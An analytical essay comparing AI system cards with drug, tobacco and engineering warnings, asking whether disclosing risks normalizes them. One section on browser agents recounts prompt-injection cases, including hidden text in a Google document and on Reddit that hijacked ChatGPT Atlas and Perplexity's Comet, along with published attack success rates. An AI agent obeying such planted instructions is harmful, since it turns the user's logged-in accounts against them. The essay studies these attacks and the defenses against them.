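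The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992) set limits on smokers' claims against cigarette makers. Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. At trial, a jury found that Liggett had failed in its duty to warn before 1966 and had broken promises in its advertising. But it also found that Cipollone had voluntarily and unreasonably faced a known danger, and assigned her 80% of the responsibility, so her estate received nothing for her injuries. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 for his own losses from the broken promises.

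The companies also had an argument that did not depend on what Cipollone knew. A 1969 law had strengthened the label and barred states from imposing other smoking and health requirements on the advertising of properly labeled cigarettes. The Court held that the law blocked claims that advertising after 1969 should have carried more or clearer warnings, as well as the claim that cheerful advertising had neutralized the official warning. A company that printed the label could therefore use advertising to draw attention away from it without facing that particular claim.

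Smokers could still sue a company for breaking explicit promises, lying deliberately, conspiring to defraud, or hiding facts it had a duty to reveal by means other than advertising. They could also sue over failures to warn before the 1969 law took effect, because the 1965 law did not block damages suits.

The strongest part of the defense therefore came from Congress, and no comparable statute protects AI developers who publish a system card. At most, a card lets them make the weaker argument that the user knew about the risk, and it can also be used against them as proof that the company knew. Even so, this history gives companies little reason to stay silent, because hiding a danger would leave them open to the kinds of claim that survived in *Cipollone*.

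Moving some responsibility to users is also reasonable when they can act on the warning. A patient with an allergy, for example, needs to know what is in a pill. The objection is stronger when users cannot see or control the danger, because the firm has then shifted the blame to them without giving them a way to avoid the harm.

### How organizations get used to warnings

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Engineers had known about heat damage to these seals since the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design assumed there would be none.

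The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the records for *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She concluded that the engineers at NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the common story that managers knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. Each time damage appeared, the engineers acknowledged it, studied it, found a reason to think it tolerable, formally accepted the risk and flew again. A safe return then became evidence that the damage was tolerable, so somewhat worse damage could pass the next review. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*, in which people come to treat as normal what they once considered a departure from how the system should work. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued against flying in the cold, but this contradicted their own earlier findings that the joint was an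 acceptable risk, and their managers overruled them.

System cards typically describe a routine in which a developer tests a model, finds a problem, explains it, accepts the risk and releases the model. In late 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Diane Vaughan's phrase "normalization of deviance" to AI, arguing that companies come to trust unreliable model output because nothing terrible has happened yet.

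But Vaughan's account depends partly on secrecy. Information about the seals was scattered across departments and contractors, and the public and the crew did not have it, so few people outside the process could say that the standard had moved. Public disclosure should help with this problem. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, it relaxed a standard to fit what it could manage, much as happened with the O-rings, but it published the change and its reasons, so GovAI and others could criticize it.

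Whether this is enough depends on whether critics have the power to stop a launch. Thiokol's engineers also objected clearly, and Challenger launched anyway. Outsiders can also get used to worsening results. If a number gets slightly worse with each card, a reviewer who compares each release only with the previous one will see nothing alarming, even by the fifth. Publication protects against this drift only if someone remembers the original standard and asks why it no longer applies. Vaughan studied a disaster, though, and organizations also accept many anomalies that never cause one.

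### Whether danger advertises power

A warning about an AI model's dangerous skill, such as finding security flaws better than most experts, might attract customers because some of them want to buy that skill. A warning that a drug may damage the liver is unlikely to have this effect. As early as 2019, some researchers accused OpenAI of a publicity stunt when it delayed the release of its full GPT-2 text generator over fears of misuse.

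A version of this argument concerns regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would favor it over smaller companies. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) notes that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, erode their commercial lead.

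Amodei answered Sacks within days. He pointed out that Anthropic had supported a California transparency law that exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and said it made no sense for Anthropic to harm startups when it sells to so many of them. This answers the charge about small American rivals fairly well, but it is a weaker answer to the charge about Chinese competitors, some of which are large.

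The dispute is mostly about motives, which are hard to establish and don't settle much, since a company can profit from a true warning. The kind of danger matters more for the question of norms. Reporting that a model could help someone build a weapon also shows customers that the model is powerful. It is hard to see how a company would gain sales by reporting that a stranger can take over a customer's AI assistant with a line of hidden text, because that shows the assistant is easy to manipulate. Cards contain both kinds of result, so the charge of marketing can be fair for some results and unreasonable for others.

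### Browser agents, 2025 and 2026

AI agents that operate a web browser are a good test of whether publishing risks makes them seem acceptable, because their makers openly described a serious flaw and released the agents anyway. These agents read web pages and act on what they read, often while the user is logged in to email or a bank. The flaw is that any page can carry a prompt injection, which is text written to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions.

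OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025, with an "agent mode" for paying subscribers. The launch post included little about prompt injection and mostly referred readers to a July system card for an earlier product, which Willison (2025) complained about in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. Soon afterward, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, gave a fuller account in a long post on X. He called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and listed OpenAI's defenses: it had trained the model to ignore malicious instructions, added systems to detect attacks, and built a "logged out mode" in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts.

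Willison credited OpenAI with admitting the problem openly, and he liked both the logged-out mode and the plan to respond quickly to new attacks. But he thought it unfair to make ordinary users decide when logging in was safe. Stuckey had described a "Watch Mode" that would pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user looked away. When Willison tried it on GitHub and a banking site, the agent kept going after he switched to another application. He remained skeptical of browser agents in general, despite OpenAI's candor.

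Others were harsher. In *OpenAI's New AI Browser Is Already Falling Victim to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Tangermann reported that a researcher had used hidden text in a Google document to make Atlas print "Trust No AI" instead of a summary, and that The Register had repeated the trick. OpenAI said on its help page that its safeguards did not remove every risk and that users should monitor the agent. Tangermann pointed out that this meant watching it spend ten minutes adding three items to a shopping cart. Agents are meant to work without being watched, so few people are likely to follow this advice for long.

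*OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in December OpenAI called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams. By then the company had trained an AI attacker to look for weaknesses, and it found strategies that human testers had missed. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan that such testing catches obvious failures but doesn't fix the basic problem, and he doubted that the tradeoff made sense for everyday users yet. Nolan gives no figure for how often attacks on Atlas succeeded.

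When Anthropic introduced its Chrome extension in August 2025, it reported that attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without its new safeguards and 11.2% with them. It limited the extension to 1,000 subscribers. In November it reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards and said this was still a meaningful risk. It also opened the extension to everyone on its most expensive consumer plan that month, and to other paying customers in December. The 2026 results for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 also suggest a decline, though changes in the tests limit the comparison.

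Even a low success rate per attempt can give a determined attacker good odds. Willison's rule is that 99% is a failing grade in security. If a defense stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The number of attempts a rate covers therefore matters. A 1% success rate per attempt would become about 14% after 15 attempts, whereas Anthropic's 2.0% for Opus 5 already accounts for 15 attempts.

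Wider release also exposes more people. If the success rate falls tenfold while the number of users grows a hundredfold, and each user meets as many attacks as before, then ten times as many attacks succeed and total harm rises, even though each user is safer. Anthropic's percentages cannot show whether total harm rose or fell, because that also depends on how many people use the extension and how often anyone attacks them.

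Judged by risk per user, Anthropic's record doesn't fit the definition of normalization, because the company widened access as measured risk fell and safeguards improved. OpenAI also added safeguards, but without comparable attack success rates, outsiders can't tell whether Atlas became safer. OpenAI's candor didn't create the market's tolerance for the flaw either, because a vulnerable browser agent was already in use before Atlas arrived. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, showed that a hidden prompt on Reddit could hijack Perplexity's Comet.

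However, calling the problem "unsolved" obscures a choice. In January 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, an audit of several browser agents. It traced the attacks to agents that shared the user's logins and could carry data from one website to another, which ordinary browsers have long prevented websites from doing. The firm did not name the products, because their makers declined coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately and publish it after a fix or a deadline.

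Trail of Bits recommended running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's accounts. The model might still follow a hidden instruction, but the attacker would have much less to steal. This separation would also remove much of the convenience that makes people want these products. Prompt injection may be unavoidable for now, but the developer decides whether to build a product that gives an agent access to someone's bank account. Disclosing only the unsolved flaw leaves out that decision, which the developer could change.

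## How drug warnings change prescribing and use

Outsiders can only guess how users of browser agents reacted to the published warnings about prompt injection. The effects of drug warnings are easier to study because insurers and health systems log each prescription, which lets researchers compare prescribing in the months before and after a warning.

### How a drug gets a boxed warning

Most serious risks go in a section of the label called Warnings and Precautions. In November 2026, the FDA ordered the makers of 12 GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes Ozempic and Zepbound, to add a rare eye risk there, as Coffey (2026) reported in *FDA orders new eye risk be listed on a dozen GLP-1s*. The agency reserves the boxed warning for life-threatening reactions that a prescriber should weigh before using the drug, harms that careful use can prevent, and restrictions on who may receive it, so the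 main audience is the prescriber. Boxed warnings date from 1979. In *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*, Bindel and Seifert (2026) counted 626 drugs that carry one and cited evidence that prescribers often fail to follow these warnings.

The FDA adds many boxed warnings years after approving a drug, because the trials that support approval are too small to reveal rare harms. Sometimes it changes the rules for using the drug at the same time. AABB's *FDA Adds Boxed Warning for Sarepta's DMD Gene Therapy* (2025) reports that two boys who could not walk died of liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, a gene therapy for muscular dystrophy. The FDA then added a boxed warning and withdrew its approval for patients who cannot walk, so researchers could not attribute any drop in Elevidys use to the warning alone.

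### Montelukast

Montelukast, a drug for asthma and hay fever, is a clearer example. The FDA approved it in 1998, issued safety alerts in 2008 and 2009 after reports of depression, aggression and suicidal thoughts, and announced a boxed warning in March 2020. It is still uncertain whether the drug causes these problems. Some studies found a higher risk, while several others and a systematic review found no link.

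Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*, followed prescriptions from October 2017 to December 2022 in the records of US commercial insurers. For each month they assembled everyone over six who had an asthma diagnosis, recent use of an inhaled asthma medicine and a full year of coverage. These monthly groups ranged from roughly 600,000 to 750,000 patients. The researchers then ran an *interrupted time series*, a design that compares the level and trend of an outcome before and after an event. Leaving aside the adjustment for seasons, the model is

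use in a given month = a + b × (months since the study began) + c × (1 after the warning, 0 before) + d × (months since the warning)

Here *a* is the starting level, *b* is the trend before the warning, *c* is any jump or drop at the warning, and *d* is any change in the trend afterward.

Among patients who had not taken the drug or a closely related one in the past year, 5.8 per 1,000 started it each month before the warning. That rate fell 29% immediately after the warning, to 4.1, and stayed low. Total use did not change immediately, but its trend turned downward by 0.9 per 1,000 a month. By December 2022, about 151.7 of every 1,000 patients had a current prescription, down 5% from 160.0 at the start of the study.

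The 5% figure slightly understates the change. Total use had been rising by about 0.2 per 1,000 a month, so it would have reached roughly 166 by the time of the warning, and the fall from that level is 8 or 9%. But the upward trend was not statistically significant, and either way the decline is much smaller than the decline in new use.

The decline in montelukast use after the warning may not reflect many people quitting. Out of 1,000 patients, about 840 were not taking the drug. If 1.7 fewer per 1,000 of them started each month, that makes about 1.4 fewer new users a month, or about 47 over the 33 months after the warning. Total use fell by much less than that. This estimate is rough because many of those 47 would have stopped again soon, but fewer starts could account for the whole decline even if no existing user stopped because of the warning.

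Shanmugam and colleagues offer some reasons why existing users stayed on the drug. Some patients and doctors may not have known about the warning. Others may have reasoned that a patient who had taken montelukast for years without problems was unlikely to develop them now, a sensible inference that new users could not make. Doctors also often prescribe montelukast after other treatments have failed, so many users had few alternatives. The small decline is therefore weak evidence that people had come to see the risk as normal.

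General disruption from the pandemic, which began in the same month as the warning, is not a good explanation for the change in prescribing, because use of other non-inhaled asthma medicines kept rising after March 2020.

### The dispute over antidepressants

The FDA first warned in 2003 that antidepressants might cause suicidal thoughts and behavior in young people. It added a boxed warning for patients under 18 in 2005 and extended it to young adults in 2007. The agency wanted the boxed warning to make doctors watch these patients more closely.

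The antidepressant warning is based on randomized trials. According to The Hospitalist, the FDA pooled 24 short trials with more than 4,400 young patients and found suicidal thoughts or behavior in 4% of those who took an antidepressant and 2% of those who took a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. A later FDA analysis of 372 trials in adults found a higher risk of suicide attempts in those under 25 and a lower risk of suicidal behavior in those over 65.

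In *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, Soumerai, Koppel, Naci and colleagues (2024) found 34 studies of what happened after the warnings and kept the 11 that met their criteria for limiting bias. Only one measured whether doctors monitored patients more, and it found no increase. Doctors monitored fewer than 5% of young patients after the warnings, KTVZ reported. The researchers urged caution about relying on one study. They had more evidence that care declined, with visits to doctors for depression falling by 20 to 40% and antidepressant use by 20 to 50%. Then poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which they used as a stand-in for suicide attempts, and suicide deaths both rose. The researchers called on the FDA to reassess the warning's risks and benefits.

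*A Tragic Unintended Consequence* (Khan, Arora and Prasad, 2026), published in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, made a similar argument and proposed moving the risk to Warnings and Precautions. Three former FDA scientists replied in *In Defense of the Boxed Warning* (Stone, Mosholder and Hammad, 2026). They have a stake in the matter, since two of them did research for the original decision, but most of their case uses public data that anyone can check. The table gives some of their figures for suicide rates, with the 2004 rate set to 1.

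| Group | 2003 | 2004 | 2007 | 2011 | 2014 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls 10–14 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 1.57 | 2.15 | 2.42 |
| Girls 15–19 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.01 | 1.21 | 1.50 | 1.54 |
| Boys 10–14 | 1.02 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.10 | 1.55 | 2.17 | 1.41 |
| Boys 15–19 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.40 | 1.07 |
| Women 55–59 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.53 | 1.60 | 1.27 |
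| Men 55–59 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.34 | 1.38 | 1.51 | 1.38 |

If the warning caused suicides among young people by keeping them off antidepressants, suicides should have risen while prescribing was low. Prescribing to young people fell by about 20% between early 2005 and the end of 2007, and their suicide rates fell too. Prescribing had returned to its 2004 level by 2011 and kept growing. Suicides among girls began to rise steeply only after that. Later the rate for boys dropped sharply while the rate for girls stayed high, although prescribing followed a similar path for both. Suicide also increased among people in their late fifties, whom the warning did not cover.

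Starting from 2004 makes this case look stronger than it is. That year was unusually bad for girls, so much of the fall by 2007 was a return to the 2003 level. But the bad year doesn't support the opposing case either, because prescribing did not drop until 2005.

Stone and colleagues also doubt that the warning caused all of the drop in prescribing. Antidepressant use fell in 2005 in every age group up to 54. Several popular brands were losing their patents around then, and manufacturers cut spending on promotion by about 35% between 2004 and 2006. A change in prescribing also could not affect most suicides, since only about 30% of people who die by suicide have had any contact with mental health services in the previous year.

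Other critics object to the measurements. *Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides* (Spielmans and colleagues, 2021) points out that one prominent study found antidepressant treatment fell by less than one percentage point. This is compatible with the large percentages in the 2024 review. If the share of teenagers taking a drug falls from 4% to 3.2%, use has dropped by a fifth, but fewer than one teenager in a hundred has lost treatment. Those teenagers would have to be at very high risk to change the national suicide rate much.

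The poisoning figures are even weaker evidence. *Here's the Real Data*, published by Mad in America, a site critical of psychiatry, reports that Catherine Barber, Matthew Miller and Deborah Azrael rejected poisonings as a reliable stand-in for suicide attempts, although the researchers who used this measure had cited their work to support it. The three wrote to The BMJ that attempts and deaths had not increased after the warnings. In their *Authors' reply*, Lu, Simon and Soumerai said they needed a stand-in because health systems record the causes of injuries inconsistently, which is a fair reason to use one, but poisonings remain a poor measure of suicide attempts.

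Soumerai, Penfold and colleagues defend the research in *Response to "Black Box Warning Did Not Cause Increased Suicides"*, reasonably pointing out that nobody can issue a national warning to a random sample of the population, so before-and-after designs are often the best available. These designs count deaths above the number projected from the earlier trend as excess. Youth suicide had been declining in the years before the warning, so they would show harm if the rate merely leveled off, even if it would have done so without the warning. The same problem arose with the hygiene grades in Los Angeles, which looked effective because an epidemic was already ending.

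In a reply published by the Cato Institute, Khan and colleagues conceded that a direct causal link is hard to establish. They attributed the delay before suicides rose to the time new labels take to reach pharmacies. That explanation fails because prescribing had fallen promptly and had recovered before the worst of the increase in suicides. They also cited Europe, where youth suicide was mostly stable or falling and labels carry no boxed warning. Stone and colleagues cite the same trend for the opposite purpose, because European labels go further and state that doctors should not use these drugs to treat depression in children. The European trend is therefore inconclusive, since the two sides disagree about whether Europe or the United States had the stronger warning.

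The warning and the publicity around it probably reduced treatment for some years, and there is little sign that they led to the monitoring the FDA wanted. The claim that they caused a large number of deaths is not well supported, though they could have caused a smaller number that is hard to distinguish from suicides with other causes.

### Overreaction and the case of varenicline

Neither of the main views about publishing risks predicts that people will give up a product that was helping them. Showing that kind of overreaction requires evidence that people stopped using the product and that they lost more than they gained by stopping. The antidepressant studies offer decent evidence that people stopped, but their evidence of net harm is weaker.

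The FDA approved varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, in May 2006, based on trials with 4,690 patients that had shown no sign of serious psychiatric effects. Reports of suicidal thoughts and erratic behavior emerged once more people were taking it. The agency published a first notice in November 2007, a public health advisory in February 2008 and a boxed warning in July 2009. In 2016 a large trial found no significant increase in psychiatric problems compared with nicotine replacement or a placebo, and that December the FDA removed the boxed warning.

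*Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration Drug Safety Communications* (Desai, Good and colleagues, 2019) tracked prescriptions. In the year after the 2008 advisory, the number of patients receiving varenicline each quarter from the Veterans Health Administration, which runs health care for former soldiers, fell 69%, from 32,581 to 10,182. Prescriptions in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, fell 38%. Use among veterans partly recovered after the FDA removed the boxed warning. Medicaid prescriptions were slightly above their old peak by mid-2016, before the removal, and reached a new high in 2018.

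The veterans' figure is so large partly because Congress and the veterans' health system acted as well as the FDA. Newspaper stories about the drug led to a congressional hearing whose title described it as "suicide-inducing". The veterans' health system then issued its own warnings and required doctors to assess patients for suicide risk before prescribing the drug. Desai and colleagues could not separate the effects of these measures from those of the FDA's. The Medicaid figure is a better guide to the effect of a warning alone.

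To estimate the harm from the warnings, the researchers assumed that without them, use among veterans would have stayed at its 2008 level. About 412,000 more veterans would then have received varenicline. At a long-term success rate of 4.99%, about 20,500 more of them would have quit smoking, which the researchers estimated would have prevented 454 deaths. They concede that readers might find this number speculative. They took quit rates and death rates from other populations, and one British study found no difference in deaths between people who used varenicline and people who used nicotine replacement. Many veterans did turn to nicotine replacement. The number using it rose by about 17,900 in the year that the number using varenicline fell by 22,400.

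Varenicline works better than nicotine patches and gum, and a large trial did not confirm the danger that drove people away from it, so in hindsight they overreacted. The FDA was not necessarily wrong to speak in 2007, when it had alarming reports and no trial that could explain them. But the large trial came out more than eight years after the first notice, and in the meantime some smokers went without a more effective drug.

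### Why some warnings change little

In July 2009, the FDA required boxed warnings on the same day for varenicline and bupropion, which people take to quit smoking under the brand name Zyban. Shanmugam and colleagues note that an earlier study found no measurable effect on bupropion prescriptions. Varenicline's boxed warning also had little effect. The number of veterans taking the drug fell by about another 2,000 in the year after the boxed warning, compared with more than 22,000 in the year after the advisory. Prescribers already knew about the risks by the time the boxed warning appeared. They may have known even earlier about bupropion's, because doctors also prescribe it as an antidepressant and the antidepressant warning therefore covered it.

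Fluoroquinolones, a group of antibiotics, fit this explanation. Prescribing declined modestly after boxed warnings about nerve damage, but not after a later warning about tears in the aorta, the body's main artery. Doctors who were still prescribing these antibiotics by then had perhaps already decided that their patients needed them. Tramadol, an opioid painkiller, is harder to explain this way, because surgeons' use of it in children around operations did not measurably change after its boxed warning.

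Shanmugam and colleagues suggest that the response to a warning depends on how severe the harm is, how good the evidence is, whether there are alternatives and how well the FDA gets the message to prescribers. These factors are plausible, but good evidence can't be essential, since the evidence against montelukast was mixed and that against varenicline was mistaken. The cases suggest that novelty and timing matter more, because warnings had their largest effects when the information was new to doctors and reached them before a patient had started the drug.

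Doctors' financial incentives may also affect how much a warning changes prescribing. Epoetin and darbepoetin treat anemia in cancer patients, and in 2007 the FDA put a boxed warning on both because they raised the risk of blood clots and early death. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2020) found in *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents* that among veterans with anemia from chemotherapy, use of epoetin fell from 22% in 2005 to 1%, and use of darbepoetin from 11% to 1%. Among patients with private insurance or Medicaid, 3 to 7% were still receiving these drugs in 2010 to 2012. Private practices could profit from each dose because insurers paid them more than the drug cost, whereas doctors in the veterans' system had no such incentive. Use among veterans was already falling before the warning, so the warning explains only part of the decline. Rates of clots and deaths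 did not fall along with use, so even when a warning changes behavior as intended, the benefit to patients may be too small to detect.

### Taking a warning away

In November 2025 the FDA began making the opposite change, removing several boxed warnings from hormone therapies for menopause, and in February 2026 it approved new labels for the first six products. It removed statements about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the box. The agency did not ask companies to delete heart disease and breast cancer from Warnings and Precautions, according to Skyscape's *Hormone Replacement Therapies Can Help Women with Bothersome Menopausal Symptoms* (2026), and systemic estrogen-only products keep a boxed warning about cancer of the uterine lining. Because most of the information stays available, the change is a rare chance to study how a warning's prominence affects prescribing and use.

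Early data suggest that the label change may have increased use. Truveta's *Estrogen-based hormone replacement therapy use is rising* (2026), an analysis by a health data company, shows prescriptions rising from 19.7 per 1,000 women in July 2025 to 23.5 in February 2026. The average increase was more than 0.5 a month, compared with about 0.1 a month over the previous seven and a half years. But an FDA panel had met in July to reconsider the warnings, four months before the agency acted, and celebrities and bestselling doctors had been promoting the treatment for some time. As with varenicline, public discussion may have caused much of the change in use before the label changed.

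### What carries over to product launches

All of these studies examine warnings that the FDA added to or removed from drugs already on sale, because an interrupted time series needs data from before the change. A drug launched with a boxed warning has no such data, and neither does an AI model released with a system card. If varenicline's risks had been public from the start, it might have gained users more slowly, with no collapse in use to observe.

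A regulator's late warning is also more alarming than a company's own account of a risk it has decided to accept. It would therefore be surprising if use of an AI model collapsed after a system card the way varenicline use did after its warning.

A doctor also stands between the warning and the patient. Doctors have training, see many patients and can be sued if they ignore a warning, so prescribing data mostly show how professionals respond. Patients may never see the boxed warning, and experiments on drug advertisements are a better guide to how ordinary people read about risks. When a large company buys an AI system, its security team acts somewhat like a prescriber, but a person who installs a browser agent at home has no one in that role.

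Drug makers also cannot remove side effects from an existing drug. Doctors can prescribe it less or supervise its use better, but the drug stays the same, so these studies can't test whether disclosure leads a firm to improve its product. Patients can often switch to another treatment, as the veterans who moved to nicotine replacement did. But a company that gives up one browser agent because of prompt injection will find a similar weakness in the others, and may have to choose between accepting the risk and doing the work by hand.

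## How people read a warning

Experiments with advertisements can isolate the effect of a warning on ordinary readers by showing one group a product with the warning and another group the same product without it. Under certain conditions, a warning may even help sell the product.

### How a warning can build trust

A company usually warns people in the same message that promotes its product. A reader may learn from the warning that the product could cause a stroke, for example, and also conclude that the advertiser is honest enough to admit it. Steinhart, Carmon and Trope (2013), in *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time*, predicted that the risk of stroke would matter more to people about to use the product, and that the advertiser's honesty would matter more to people further in time from using it. People think about distant things in general terms, so they give less weight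 to details such as side effects. If the researchers are right, a warning should hurt sales at first and help them later.

In the first of four experiments, 71 smokers in Israel saw an advertisement for an unfamiliar brand of cigarettes. For half of them it included a warning about the risks of smoking. They could then order packs at $2 each, for delivery either within a day or in three months. (Nobody actually received any cigarettes.)

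| Average number of packs ordered | Advertisement with warning | Advertisement without warning |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery within a day | 0.75 | 3.00 |
| Delivery in three months | 5.16 | 0.87 |

The warning cut orders for quick delivery by three-quarters. But among smokers who expected to wait three months, those who had seen the warning ordered about six times as many packs as those who had not.

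The same reversal appeared when the delay came between the advertisement and the decision. When they had to decide at once, women who used artificial sweeteners bought far less of a new one if its advertisement carried a warning (0.33 packages against 5.50). Two weeks later, the women who had seen the warning bought more (2.92 against 0.80). In an experiment with a hair-loss drug, men who rated the advertisement immediately found it equally trustworthy with or without a warning. After two weeks, those who had seen the warning trusted the advertisement more (4.88 against 3.35 on a seven-point scale) and found the drug more attractive.

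Memory may explain part of this. In a follow-up, some women were asked what they recalled about the sweetener advertisement within minutes, and others days later. Judges classed 21% of what the first group recalled as general, such as "I saw a warning", compared with 63% for the second group.

The samples are too small to put much weight on this pattern. Each group in the cigarette experiment had about 20 people, so one person who orders 20 packs raises the group's average by a whole pack. The group that averaged 5.16 packs had a standard deviation of 7.38, so a few people must have placed very large orders. Four of the comparisons that support the theory, including the drop in orders for quick delivery, have p-values between 0.05 and 0.06, around the conventional limit for statistical significance. The effect also needs more evidence than usual because it surprises experts. Steinhart and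 colleagues point out that 23 marketing professors failed to predict it.

The experiments also don't show whether people react differently when they think the company chose to give the warning, which is what matters most for launch disclosure. Steinhart and colleagues tried to test this in pilot studies, but most participants did not believe that the advertiser had given the warning voluntarily. People might trust a voluntary warning more than a compulsory one, or it might frighten them more if they suspect that a company would volunteer only a serious danger.

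If the effect is real, it is a plausible way that publishing risks could make them seem acceptable to users. Someone who reads about an AI agent's weaknesses at launch and subscribes three months later may remember little about them but still think of the company as open about them.

### Minor harms next to serious ones

A serious warning can also lose force when it appears beside minor ones. American drug commercials are known for long lists of side effects that run from suicidal thoughts to dry mouth. FDA rules encouraged these lists by asking for frequent side effects as well as severe ones. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements*, tested whether such lists produce a *dilution effect*, in which people judge a list of serious harms as less severe once it also includes minor ones.

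This probably happens because people average the severity of side effects instead of adding it up. Suppose a reader scores two serious side effects at 9 and 8 out of 10, for an average of 8.5. If the advertisement also mentions a headache (3) and dry mouth (2), the average falls to 5.5, so the drug seems milder even though more side effects are listed.

In the first experiment, 804 Americans listened to a real commercial for Cymbalta, an antidepressant. Half heard the full 78-second version, and half heard a 75-second version that left out three minor side effects. The people who heard the full version rated the side effects as less severe. They also remembered more of the major side effects than the other group did, so they had not simply stopped listening. Later experiments found the same result with printed material for insomnia, depression and attention deficit disorder drugs.

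Six experiments included 3,059 people, and the pooled analysis used 2,855 of them. It found that the two groups' average ratings differed by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.285). If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 61% of the people who saw only serious harms rated them above the average rating for the full list, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The difference is modest, but this evidence is much stronger than the evidence on trust because the samples are large and the result kept recurring.

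One could object that the participants were right. They may have taken the "overall severity" of four side effects to mean the severity of the typical one, which is milder when the list includes dry mouth. In one of the experiments, participants also rated how safe the drug would be to take, and the effect still appeared, which partly answers the objection.

The evidence that long lists make drugs more appealing is weaker. In three of the experiments, including the one with the commercial, Sivanathan and Kakkar report no direct effect on how attractive people found the drug. Their evidence is indirect. The full list lowered severity ratings, and people who gave lower ratings tended to like the drug more.

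The last experiment found a simple remedy, which was to print the serious side effects in large, bold red type and the minor ones in ordinary black. People then judged the full list to be as severe as the serious harms alone. Order did not seem to matter, since severity ratings in a separate test with 200 people were about the same whether the minor harms came before or after the serious ones.

A system card of more than 200 pages mixes grave and routine results on a far larger scale. It may report that a model could help someone make a biological weapon alongside dozens of test results that came out as expected. If readers average the results, each routine one makes the model seem a little safer, even when the developer includes it for completeness. But if the developer left the routine results out, outsiders could no longer tell whether it had run those tests. The drug experiments suggest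 keeping the full list and making the worst results look different from the rest, since putting them first may not be enough.

But an advertisement listing four side effects is very different from a document that hardly anyone reads from start to finish. Specialists will go to the chapter they care about. Most other people will see only a summary or a news story, which probably leads with the most alarming result, and that may heighten their sense of the risk rather than dilute it.

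A separate short document could help the people in between. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) asked 235 people to write an email for or against a proposed AI system, using either a full report on its risks and benefits or a brief card. Developers, compliance experts and members of the public all worked faster and wrote better emails with the card. The researchers did not test whether the card made anyone use AI more carefully. They cite earlier research in which ordinary readers found a short model card easier to understand than a long one, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short one. If that holds more widely, a developer that wants its model to seem trustworthy has a small reason to prefer the long version.

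### Whether people take more risks when they feel safer

Another common argument against publicizing risks and safeguards draws on *risk compensation*, which means taking more risk because one feels better protected. The idea became famous through a dispute over US rules that, from 1968, required new safety features in cars, such as seat belts. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers of safer cars can trade some of that safety for something else, such as arriving sooner. According to *Give PrEP a chance* (Rojas Castro, Delabre and Molina, 2019), he concluded that the standards had not reduced traffic deaths overall and had increased pedestrian deaths. The paper adds that later work proved these results wrong.

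The strongest form of the theory, from 1982, compares people to thermostats. They have a level of risk they are comfortable with, and if a safety measure takes them below it, they behave more dangerously until they return to it. If this were generally true, safety measures would not make people safer.

People do not generally seem to take more risks when they feel protected. *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (2020) collected systematic reviews on helmets for cyclists and skiers, circumcision and daily pills to prevent HIV, and vaccination against the virus that causes cervical cancer. None of the reviews found good evidence that protected people behaved more dangerously. The article also examined six randomized trials of face masks, covering 2,042 households, student residences and pilgrims' tents. People in the mask groups did not wash their hands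 less, and in two trials they reported washing them more. However, the trials did not measure whether mask wearers stood closer to others, which is where one would most expect them to take more risks.

Other studies do find that people take more risks when they have safety equipment. Vertlib, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?*, review research in which men cycled faster with a helmet on, drivers with airbags drove more aggressively, and seat belt laws were associated with more deaths, including among pedestrians and cyclists. For most of these findings, they also cite a study that found no such effect. Their own data cover 2.6 million cars in Israel in 2018. Car models with systems that warn the driver about lane drift, a car ahead or a pedestrian had roughly 11 to 14% more speeding tickets than comparable models without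 them. The difference held only for drivers prone to other violations, identified by their parking tickets. Because the study compares car models, the difference could also arise if people who like to speed buy better-equipped cars.

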